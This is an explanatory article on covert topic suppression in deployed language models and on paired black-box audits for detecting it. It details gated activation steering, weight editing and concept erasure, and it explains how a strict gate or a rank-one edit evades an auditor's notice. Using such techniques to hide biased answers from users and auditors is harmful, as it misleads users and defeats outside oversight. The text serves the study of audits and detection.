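# Detecting hidden suppression in deployed language models with paired black-box audits

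## Suppression inside a model and the paired audit

Large language models are programs that continue a text, which companies offer to the public as chatbots and build into other software, such as tools that summarise news or screen job applicants. The company that serves a model can change the model's answers about a group or topic without users noticing. Representation-level suppression weakens those answers by changing the model's activations (the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt) or its weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training) rather than its visible instructions. An outsider who suspects this can usually examine only the answers. The natural test is a paired audit, in which the auditor sends prompts that are identical except for one attribute, such as a name or a country, and compares the answers.

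The threat is so far hypothetical. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes how a company could steer a model's answers without disclosing it, but offers no evidence that any large provider does so.

### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to it: attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network works further on what has gathered at that position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as a sum, which in simplified notation reads

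hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + fₖ

where hₖ is the vector after layer k, and aₖ and fₖ are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward network. The numbers in hₖ are the token's activations at that layer. Researchers also call them representations, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the two words interchangeably. For a sense of scale, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. That makes about 131,000 activations for a single token, and someone who only reads the answer sees none of them.

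The weights determine what each layer adds. They are the same for every user, but the model computes new activations for each prompt.

After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose only two words are possible, "excellent" with a score of 2 and "adequate" with a score of 1. The model then writes "excellent" 73% of the time. If someone lowers the score of "excellent" by 2, it appears only 27% of the time. The model can still write the word, so no single answer looks censored.

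The system draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs, and a small change in the probabilities near the start of an answer can affect everything after it. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities, or log probabilities, with the answer, but many return only text.

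### Where suppression can sit

A deployed system is more than a model, and a company can weaken an answer at several points on its way to the user.

| Place | What the company changes | Representation-level? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights as a whole, through the choice of data and feedback | No |
| Weight editing | A small, targeted set of weights in a finished model, permanently | Yes |
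| Activation steering | The activations, by adding or removing a vector while the model runs | Yes |
| Hidden instructions | Text that the model reads before the user's prompt | No |
| Output filter | A separate program that blocks or replaces the finished answer | No |

Hidden instructions and output filters do not change the model's own computation. Because instructions are text, users can sometimes extract them. Camargo points out that steering adds nothing to the prompt for users to extract. A company can also gate the steering so that it acts only when the activations show that a chosen topic is present, and the model behaves normally on everything else. Camargo's list is longer than the table and includes retrieved documents, sampling settings and direct changes to the logits. Changes to the logits fall just outside the definition because they act after the final layer.

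Training also changes a model's weights, but this section treats it separately from editing because it shapes all of the model's behaviour at once, mostly through data that nobody selected with a particular group in mind. The distinction is not sharp, however. The journalist Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 further training on just 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model produced the more Beijing-friendly answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original. A company that deliberately retrained a model this way would achieve much of what it could by editing the model.

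### What suppression looks like from outside

Refusal is the most recognisable form of suppression, and two studies of political censorship distinguish it from less obvious forms. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) treats refusals as hard censorship and selective omission as soft censorship, and measures both. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) measures only explicit refusals, which are easier to count. But a company that wanted to hide its suppression would presumably avoid refusals, so counting only refusals would miss the cases that matter most here.

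Less obvious forms of suppression need other measures. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu recorded the length and accuracy of answers as well as refusals. Because refusals are short, they also compared lengths with refusals excluded. In one clear example of omission, a model asked about internet censorship in China replied that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and did not mention the Great Firewall. When a model rates or ranks things, it can also suppress something by giving it a lower score or rank.

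An invented example shows how these forms combine. A foundation uses a model to assess grant applications. The auditor writes two versions of one application from a cultural association with 300 members, twelve years of activity and audited accounts. One version says the association serves the Verani community and the other says it serves the Tolari community (both names are made up). The auditor asks the model for a short assessment of each version, with a score out of ten.

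| | Verani version | Tolari version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 140 words | 60 words |
| Facts mentioned | Members, years of activity, audited accounts | Members, years of activity |
| Judgement | "A strong candidate for funding" | "May merit consideration" |
| Score | 8 | 6 |

The Tolari answer contains no refusal and no false statement, so it looks suspicious only when compared with the other answer in the pair. One pair is still weak evidence, because the model samples its tokens at random and the next run might favour the Tolari. The auditor therefore needs to find a tendency across many pairs.

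### The résumé study and its descendants

Social scientists developed this design to detect discrimination by employers, who do not usually explain their rejections either. British researchers were sending out matched written applications by 1970. In the best-known study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, usually four to an advertisement. They used birth records to find distinctively White or African-American first names, asked people in public places in Chicago whether they read the names that way, and then assigned the names to résumés at random. A paired audit that uses a marker of an applicant's group, such as a name, is also called a correspondence audit.

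Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. Names were assigned at random, so the same résumé went out under both kinds of name, and differences in qualifications could not explain the gap. Earlier studies had sent pairs of actors to job interviews, but the two actors were never quite alike, and they knew what the study was about.

When the results are grouped by employer, about 88% of the 1,323 advertisements produced equal treatment, mostly because nobody got a call. Employers favoured White applicants in 111 cases and African-American applicants in 46, so all the evidence about the direction of the bias came from these 157 advertisements. Audits of language models likewise depend on discordant pairs, those whose two answers receive different scores, and there may be few of them.

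Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they measured callbacks rather than job offers, and that a name only suggests race and some employers may not have noticed it. Averages can also hide differences between occupations. In a much larger audit, *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analysed 36,880 applications and found that Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below White men's in management jobs but only 1.7 points below in office and administrative work. This problem is worse for an auditor looking for suppression that switches on for one topic, because prompts on other topics will dilute the effect.

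The same design is easy to apply to language models. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) wrote 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, and varied only the person's age, race and gender, producing 9,450 prompts. They measured the probability the model gave to "yes" instead of recording its answer. Anthropic's Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured older people. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the prompt suggested them only through a name, so an auditor who relies on names alone may underestimate a disparity.

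A model is easier to audit than an employer in two ways. The auditor can send a model the same text twice with one word changed, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different résumés. The auditor can also query a model as often as the budget allows, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out in comparing audits of AI systems with audits of a firm's hiring.

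### False alarms, missed effects and access

A paired audit can show a difference that does not exist if one group gets worse answers by chance. The false positive rate is the probability of this happening when the model treats both versions alike. Auditors commonly accept a rate of 5%. At that rate, an auditor who tests twenty topics on a model with no disparities should expect one false positive on average.

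An audit can also miss a real difference. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that the test detects with a stated power, usually 80%, and it shrinks as the number of pairs grows. A finding of no difference is hard to interpret without this figure. For example, an audit with a minimum detectable effect of ten percentage points would probably miss the 3.2-point gap that the résumé study found.

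The auditor's other options depend on access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three main levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as output probabilities or some activations. White-box access lets the auditor read and change the weights and activations. Usage varies, and in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) the typical grey-box investigator is a business that deploys someone else's model and has the logs and hidden instructions but not the weights. An auditor who has a copy of the base model but cannot look inside the system the company serves also fits best in the grey-box level.

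Outsiders mostly get black-box access, the lowest level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) contrasts external researchers, who often depend on it, with internal teams, who may have full access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a proposal for applying the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, suggests that black-box access might be enough when a developer releases a minor update. That may be sensible for dangerous capabilities, but it is less reassuring for suppression, because a weight edit could be released as a minor update.

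### Is there a difference, did someone put it there, and how?

An accusation of suppression needs evidence beyond a measured difference in models' answers, and a recent audit shows why. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports tests of ten commercial models by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 the researchers gave each model the same seven requests about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions, five of which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. They repeated every prompt five times and collected 13,524 answers. When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused 14% of the time for the permissive jurisdictions and 34% for the restrictive ones.

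Black-box access was enough to find a difference. The researchers counted evasive answers, such as a satirical poem with no criticism in it, as refusals. Their automatic labels agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

It is much harder to tell whether anyone intended the difference. Changing the name on a résumé leaves the applicant's qualifications the same, but changing the target of a flyer from King Charles to the King of Thailand adds legal risks. A model could have learned caution from text about those laws without anyone at the company wanting it to. The Oversight Board lists deliberate restrictions, biases in training data and interactions between alignment methods as possible causes, but says it cannot tell which are at work. Asking the models does not help, because some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then produced the flyer about Donald Trump.

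Even proof of intent would not show which mechanism was responsible. The Board had ruled out one possible mechanism by switching off the cloud providers' optional content filters, but an outsider usually cannot do that. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access does not let an auditor study a filter separately from the model behind it.

Camargo states the difficulty mathematically. Let P be the probability that an untouched model gives to a token, and Q the probability that the auditor observes. If the company adds log(Q/P) to each token's score, softmax returns exactly Q, provided that P is above zero wherever Q is. A different model with no adjustment could produce the same Q from its weights alone. In the earlier example, "excellent" may appear 27% of the time because someone subtracted 2 from its score, or because the weights produced the lower score. Collecting more answers will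 not show which happened. The argument assumes that the two models match exactly, but a real steering vector is less precise and may well leave traces. Camargo also accepts that log probabilities or a reproducible copy of the model can rule out many of the possible explanations.

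## A steering vector that switches on for one topic

Steering that acts on every prompt is hard to hide. A vector strong enough to make a model refuse questions about one group will usually make it refuse questions about cooking too, and users will notice. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi et al., 2024) introduced a gate that switches the vector on only for chosen kinds of prompt.

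Conditional activation steering, or CAST, was designed for content moderation and specialised assistants. Under a typical rule, the model refuses if the prompt is about hate speech, but a company could substitute an ethnic group or a political party. CAST does not change the model's weights, and most of the experiments take less than an hour to replicate, so cost would not deter anyone.

### Two vectors from contrasting examples

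CAST needs a behaviour vector, which pushes the model towards a behaviour such as refusal, and a condition vector, which represents a type of prompt. Lee and colleagues extracted both by running contrasting examples through the model and comparing the activations.

For refusal, they took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, and attached typical openings of refusals and compliant answers. "Explain dark matter" might continue with "Sorry I can't" in one version and "Sure! Let me" in the other. Combining the 100 instructions with 100 openings gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the activations over the opening words only, because the two versions differ there.

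The researchers built the condition vector by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. A language model wrote 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories, 4,050 in all, and the researchers matched each one with a random harmless instruction from Alpaca. This time they averaged the activations over every token.

The remaining steps are the same for both. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the overall mean and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most. If the two kinds of example differ strongly, that direction separates them, and it becomes the vector for the layer. Many other steering methods instead subtract one group's average activation from the other's.

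### How the gate works

CAST changes the activations according to the formula

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

where h is the vector of activations at a layer, h′ is its replacement, v is the behaviour vector and α sets the strength of the push. The rest of the formula is the gate. The term proj_c h is the part of h that lies along the condition vector c, and sim is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align regardless of their lengths. The projection always lies on the same line as c, so the similarity works out as |h · c| / (|h| |c|). It is 0 when h is perpendicular to c and 1 when the two lie on one line. The function f compares this number with a threshold θ and returns 1 if the gate should open and 0 if it should not.

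For a two-dimensional example, let c = (1, 0), v = (0, −1), α = 2 and θ = 0.5. A prompt with h = (3, 4) has a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6, so the gate opens and h′ = (3, 2). A prompt with h = (1, 4) has a similarity of about 0.24, so the gate stays closed and h′ = h = (1, 4).

In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 32 layers, Lee and colleagues checked the condition at layer 7 and added the behaviour vector at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24. The gate opened when the similarity was below 0.048, because at some layers the targeted prompts have lower similarity than other prompts. The researchers searched over layers, thresholds and directions of comparison for the combination that best separated their training examples. They also applied tanh to the projection to make the gate more predictable.

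The software checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition is met, it applies the vector to every token of the answer. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) follows the same procedure when it compares CAST with another method.

### What the gate achieved

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to extract the vectors. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

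| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, no gate | Harmful, gated | Harmless, original | Harmless, no gate | Harmless, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
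| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

Most of the models became useless without the gate. With it, they refused far more harmful prompts than before in six of seven cases, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The absolute refusal rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained a word from a list that included "sorry" and "harmful". A helpful answer about harmful chemicals would therefore count as a refusal.

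Harmful and harmless prompts are also easy to tell apart. Lee and colleagues came closer to suppressing a topic in a second experiment, where they had GPT-4o rewrite Alpaca prompts to touch on sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health while keeping a similar sentence structure. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law". A condition vector for one category then made Hermes 2 Pro refuse mainly prompts in that category. They could also join several conditions with "or", or reverse the comparison so that the model answered on one topic and refused everything else.

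### Why a closed gate leaves nothing to find

Suppose the gate stays closed for a prompt x. Then f = 0, the added term vanishes and h′ = h. The later layers receive the same numbers as in the unmodified model, so they produce the same logits and the same probabilities for the first token. Whichever token the system draws, the same reasoning applies to the next one. If P′ is the probability of an answer y under the steered model and P its probability under the unmodified model, then

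P′(y | x) = P′(y₁ | x) · P′(y₂ | x, y₁) · … = P(y | x)

An auditor who sends only off-topic prompts therefore cannot detect the vector, however many answers they collect. A test with a 5% false positive rate will flag the model 5% of the time whether or not the vector is there. Log probabilities do not help, because they are also identical with and without the vector. Someone with access to the weights has other options, such as training the model to report steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes this method, and a later section discusses it.

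Ungated steering gives the auditor much more evidence than gated steering because it replaces h with h + αv on every prompt, which shifts the probabilities behind practically every answer. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this shift on neutral prompts using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. They tuned each vector's strength until the divergence lay between 0.09 and 0.11. For weak vectors, the divergence grows with the square of the strength, so a company that halved α would cut it to about a quarter, while a closed gate would reduce it to exactly zero.

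Ungated steering can affect behavior unrelated to its target. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) steered models to judge logical arguments by their form, then measured perplexity on unrelated web pages. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, rose by 2% for a small Llama model on English text and by 12% for Gemma 2 9B on Chinese. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found that steering against hallucination also shifted political answers to the left in Gemma 2 2B and to the right in Llama 3.1 8B. An auditor studying a model's political answers might therefore detect the effects of a vector meant for something else.

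A paired audit of a gated model works best when one prompt switches the steering vector on and the other doesn't. The previous section's two grant applications, one for the invented Verani community and one for the Tolari, can reveal the gate if it responds only to the Tolari. If it responds to minority associations in general, both assessments suffer and the comparison may show no gap, so the auditor also needs a version that mentions no minority.

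The gate may also stay closed for both prompts. If the condition vector is averaged over whole prompts, a name that appears once in a long application may have little effect on whether the gate opens. Prompts in which the group is prominent are more likely to open it, though they look less like ordinary use.

### Softer and finer gates

Later researchers have mostly tried to make the gate more accurate and to reduce the damage that steering does to the text. Valentino and colleagues argue that averaging many examples into a single condition vector loses information. Their method, K-CAST, stores the activations of individual examples and classifies a new prompt by a vote among the nearest ones. They compared it with an adapted form of CAST that uses one condition vector for valid arguments and another for invalid ones. On Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on the logic task rose from 77.8% to 81.0% with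 the adapted CAST and to 92.6% with K-CAST, though K-CAST did slightly worse than CAST on Qwen 2.5 3B. Both methods used the classification to decide whether to add or subtract the steering vector, not whether to apply it, so the result shows better recognition of prompts rather than better concealment.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) varies the strength of steering instead of switching it on or off. At each layer, a small classifier estimates how much a token resembles the unwanted content and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which sets the steering strength for that token. The classifier needs only 32 examples of unwanted content and 32 of neutral content. It adds 2d + 2 operations per token for vectors of d numbers, or about 8,200 when d is 4,096. This is a tiny fraction of the layer's own computation, so response times are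 unlikely to reveal the classifier.

A dial of this kind never reaches exactly zero, so off-topic answers come from a slightly different distribution than before, which weakens the closed-gate argument. The same applies to *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the gate with a matrix Δ, so that h′ = h + λΔh, where λ sets the strength. They chose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for ordinary prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. An auditor with log probabilities and a copy of the original model might detect the small change on ordinary prompts, but someone who reads only the text probably would not.

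Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, observed that all these gates decide when to steer but then push on every number in the vector. Many of those numbers carry no information about the topic, and changing them only disturbs the text. GAPS adds two gates that work on each number, or dimension, separately:

h′ = h + α · g(h) · (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

Here g is the gate from CAST or the dial from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. m_sep and m_post contain only zeros and ones.

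The separability gate, m_sep, is fixed in advance. For each dimension, the researchers calculated the probability that a random example about the topic has a higher value than a random example about something else. A probability of 0.5 means the dimension carries no information about the topic. With 700 examples of each kind, GAPS keeps only dimensions that score below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. The posterior gate, m_post, works while the model writes. It fits one bell curve to each dimension's values in examples about the topic and another to its values in other examples, and steers the dimension only if its current value is more probable under the topic's curve.

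The researchers compared methods at the strongest setting that raised perplexity by no more than 5% and lowered performance on a general knowledge test by no more than 3%. In Gemma 3 4B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 6.52% to 3.52% with the dial alone and to 0.48% with the two extra gates. Most of the improvement came from the posterior gate. Strong steering leaves clues such as clumsy or incoherent text, and GAPS can suppress more for the same loss of quality. When g is a hard gate and stays closed, h′ still equals h exactly.

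Unlike the original CAST, GAPS evaluates g at every step of the answer, so the gate can open halfway through. This gives auditors something to look for, because the answer to a general question, such as a request for a history of a region, might start normally and change when the model reaches the suppressed group.

### When the gate makes mistakes

The results of Lee and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often their gate missed its target. Let p be the share of harmful prompts that open the gate. If the gate opens equally often for prompts that the original model would refuse and for those it would answer, then

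gated refusal rate = p · ungated rate + (1 − p) · original rate

For Hermes 2 Pro, 83.3 = 98.0p + 19.3(1 − p), which gives p = 0.81. The same calculation gives p between 0.76 and 0.83 for five of the other models, so the gate probably missed about one targeted prompt in five in these six models. The calculation fails for Qwen 1.5 32B, which refused more with the gate than without it. Missed triggers reduce the average difference between the two sides of a paired audit, so the audit needs more pairs, as the section on sample size shows.

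Disguised requests probably fail to trigger the steering more often. Sheng and colleagues tested CAST on jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in a story or a code to get around a model's refusals. On Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST blocked 67% of them on average, while a refusal vector that was always on blocked them all. The two methods used different vectors, so missed triggers may not explain the whole gap. Still, an auditor who refers to a group indirectly to make the prompts look natural risks not triggering the steering.

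By the same estimate, between 0.6% and 7% of the harmless prompts opened the gate in those six models. These false triggers are the auditor's best chance of noticing suppression without guessing the topic. They can occur even on unrelated topics. Sheng and colleagues found that CAST reduced accuracy to zero on two sets of mathematics problems in all three models they tested, apparently because the gate misclassified the problems as harmful. The same models lost no more than six percentage points on safe questions that sound dangerous. A company would soon notice if its chatbot refused mathematics problems, so the false triggers that remain in a deployed system are likely to be less obvious.

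False triggers also depend on the prompts developers use to set the threshold. Siu and colleagues calibrated a CAST gate on Alpaca prompts and found that it opened too often when they steered against bias, because the bias questions were too similar to the Alpaca prompts. In most of their tests, gating reduced side effects on other behaviour but did not eliminate them.

The choice of threshold trades one kind of error for the other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measures how much of the steering's benefit, and how much of its harm on other questions, remains when a gate is used. In a Llama model, a loose threshold kept 91% of the benefit and 63% of the harm, while the strictest kept 54% and 19%. In a Qwen model, a moderate threshold kept 86% of the benefit and 36% of the harm. A company that wanted to avoid detection would choose a strict threshold and accept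 weaker suppression.

Neighbouring topics are still worth testing. When Lee and colleagues restricted a model to one category and made it refuse the rest, the restriction worked better for categories whose prompts differed more in meaning from the others. A gate for the Tolari might therefore also open for their language, their region or a closely related people. An auditor could order prompts by how close they are to the suspected topic and check whether the answers weaken as the prompts get closer. This would help locate the effect, but a bias learned in training could produce the same pattern.

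### Refusing a topic or making it less prominent

Once the gate switches the behaviour vector on, that vector determines what the auditor can measure. Most of the experiments above steer models towards refusal or away from toxic language. A company that wanted to suppress a group quietly would more likely lower the group's salience, so that the model mentions it less often, says less about it or ranks it lower. These two kinds of steering should affect the outcomes of a paired audit differently.

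| Outcome | Steering towards refusal | Steering that lowers salience |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Rises sharply | Changes little |
| Length | Falls | May fall as details drop out |
| Mentions of the group | May continue, inside the refusal | Fall |
| Facts and praise | Disappear from refused answers | Become fewer or weaker |
| Score or rank | Often missing | Lower |

GAPS provides the clearest evidence that salience can be steered. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove seven everyday concepts, including football, churches and balloons, from a model's text. Another language model judged whether each continuation referred to the concept, even without using the word. Under the same limits on quality loss, CAST reduced Gemma 3 4B's references to the concepts to 65% of their original level, and adding GAPS reduced them to 49%.

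Steering does not always produce the outcome developers aim for. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, using refusal sentences as the target. Given a story about a monkey that eats 20 bananas a day, one steered version went on to talk about pieces of cheese instead of refusing. An auditor who expected refusals would have recorded this as an ordinary answer.

The researchers chose bananas to avoid printing offensive material, and they acknowledge that others could use the method for censorship. Neither experiment involved a social group or asked the model to assess anyone, so it is unknown how much the method would change a score like the Tolari application's.

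## Editing the weights to remove a topic

A company that steers a model has to run extra code every time the model answers. If it edits the weights instead, it does the work once, and the edited model runs on standard software at its normal speed. Anyone who downloads a copy gets the edit too. But an ordinary weight edit has no gate to restrict it to the target topic, so it may also change answers about other topics. An auditor can use those changes only if they are large enough to measure.

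### A layer as a store of facts

Researchers developed weight editing mainly to correct facts. The starting point is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, stores facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the activations of the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the name did much to bring the answer back. The average effect there was 6.6 percentage points for the feed-forward networks and 1.6 for attention.

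ROME changes one of these feed-forward networks. The network multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a key-value store. The vector k that reaches W is the key, which represents the subject. The product Wk is the value, which carries what the model remembers about the subject, and the layer adds it to the token's activations. To change one memory, ROME replaces W with

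W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

- k∗ is the subject's key, averaged over a small set of texts that end with the subject's name.
- v∗ is the value that the layer should return for that key. The researchers searched for a vector that made the new answer probable but barely changed how the model continued the phrase "[subject] is a".
- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. It records which directions keys usually point in, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
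- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix, and a row times a column gives a single number.

The edit is "rank-one" because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row. For the subject's own key, the fraction cancels and W′k∗ = v∗. For any other key k, the output changes by s · (v∗ − Wk∗), where

s = (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

A two-dimensional example shows how this affects other topics. Let W be the identity matrix, so that each value equals its key, and let C be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, because keys in ordinary text vary more in their first number. The invented Tolari community has the key k∗ = (1, 1), and the second number of its value represents praise. The company wants v∗ = (1, 0). Then C⁻¹k∗ = (0.25, 1), the denominator is 1.25 and v∗ − Wk∗ = (0, −1). The top row of W′ remains (1, 0) and the bottom row becomes (−0.2, 0.2).

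| Key | Original value | Edited value | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the Tolari | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0), a common direction | (1, 0) | (1, −0.2) | 0.2 |
| (0, 1), a rare direction | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| (4, −1) | (4, −1) | (4, −1) | 0 |

Without C, the common and rare directions would both have s = 0.5. With C, ROME shifts the damage to the rare directions, which ordinary text seldom uses. This is good engineering, but it makes the edit harder to notice.

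### Projecting a topic out of a layer

ROME changes one fact at a time, and a company that wanted a model to say less about a whole community would have to list and edit every fact about it. A second kind of edit removes a direction instead:

W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

Here r is a vector of length 1 that represents the concept, and I is the identity matrix. For any input z, the edited layer returns Wz − r(rᵀWz), which is the old output minus its component along r. In the example above, r = (0, 1), so the edit sets the bottom row of W to zero and removes praise from the output for every key, not just the Tolari's.

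Editing the weights to remove a topic is a permanent form of activation steering. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that one can remove the concept's direction r from the activations while the model runs, using h′ = h − r(rᵀh), or get the same result without extra computation at run time by editing every matrix that writes to those activations. Multiplying rrᵀ by a number between 0 and 1 weakens the concept without removing it. Steering that adds a constant vector can't be built into a weight matrix this way. A bias term could hold the vector, but many recent models have none.

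*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives an approximate equivalence between weight updates and steering, though the equivalence may fail when the changes are large. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering vectors into edits of individual weight components.

Glass and colleagues tested the projection on refusal in five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Removing or weakening the refusal direction cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. Strengthening a direction for brevity shortened answers from 108 tokens to 61. An auditor might notice shorter answers, but only if the edit shortens some answers more than others or the auditor has a copy of the original model.

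### Paraphrases, consequences and neighbours

To suppress a topic, an edit must work for more than one exact wording. Meng and colleagues tested this by inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, each into a fresh copy of the model. The first two columns below give the share of cases in which the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The third gives the share in which it still gave the true answer a higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

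| Model | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary further training | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The edit carried over to paraphrases and lowered scores on similar subjects by less than three points. Accuracy on unrelated facts from another dataset was 24.2% both before and after the edit. The researchers warn that this second test is insensitive because damage is most likely on similar subjects.

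Edits spread less well to facts that follow logically from the edited one. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, covers RippleEdits, a test with 5,000 edits. Methods that changed the weights updated fewer than half of the connected facts, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. ROME also edits a fact in only one direction. After an edit to what the model says about the Space Needle, a question about Seattle's landmarks can still bring up the old association. An auditor could therefore ask about the Tolari, then ask questions to which the Tolari are the answer. A mismatch would be evidence of an edit but not proof, since Meng and colleagues found that models store the two directions separately even without one.

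### What happens when an edit removes a whole topic

Recent work on erasing topics comes closer to suppression. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduced PISCES, which splits the vectors in a model's feed-forward weights into interpretable features and removes those that match a topic. The paper compares PISCES with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which edit lists of facts, and with ELM and RMU, which train the model further. The comparison covers eleven topics, with 50 open questions about each. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B after each method is applied, as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

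| Method | Target topic | Similar topics | General knowledge | Target topic after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES removed most of the model's ability to discuss a topic and reduced its general knowledge by 0.6%, within the researchers' margin of error of 1.5 points. It reduced knowledge of similar topics about twenty times as much. The Republic of Ireland was one of the topics on which it worked best, so it can suppress a country as well as a sport or a novel. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that others could use the method for censorship.

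The projection formula itself does more damage. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested a version that removes topic directions from feed-forward weights across the layers, using 18 topics. After this edit, Llama 3.1 8B had 10.7% accuracy on open questions about the target topic, 53.2% on similar topics and 58.7% on general knowledge. When they only added random noise to the vectors of a few topic words, the accuracies were 47.4%, 75.9% and 64.6%.

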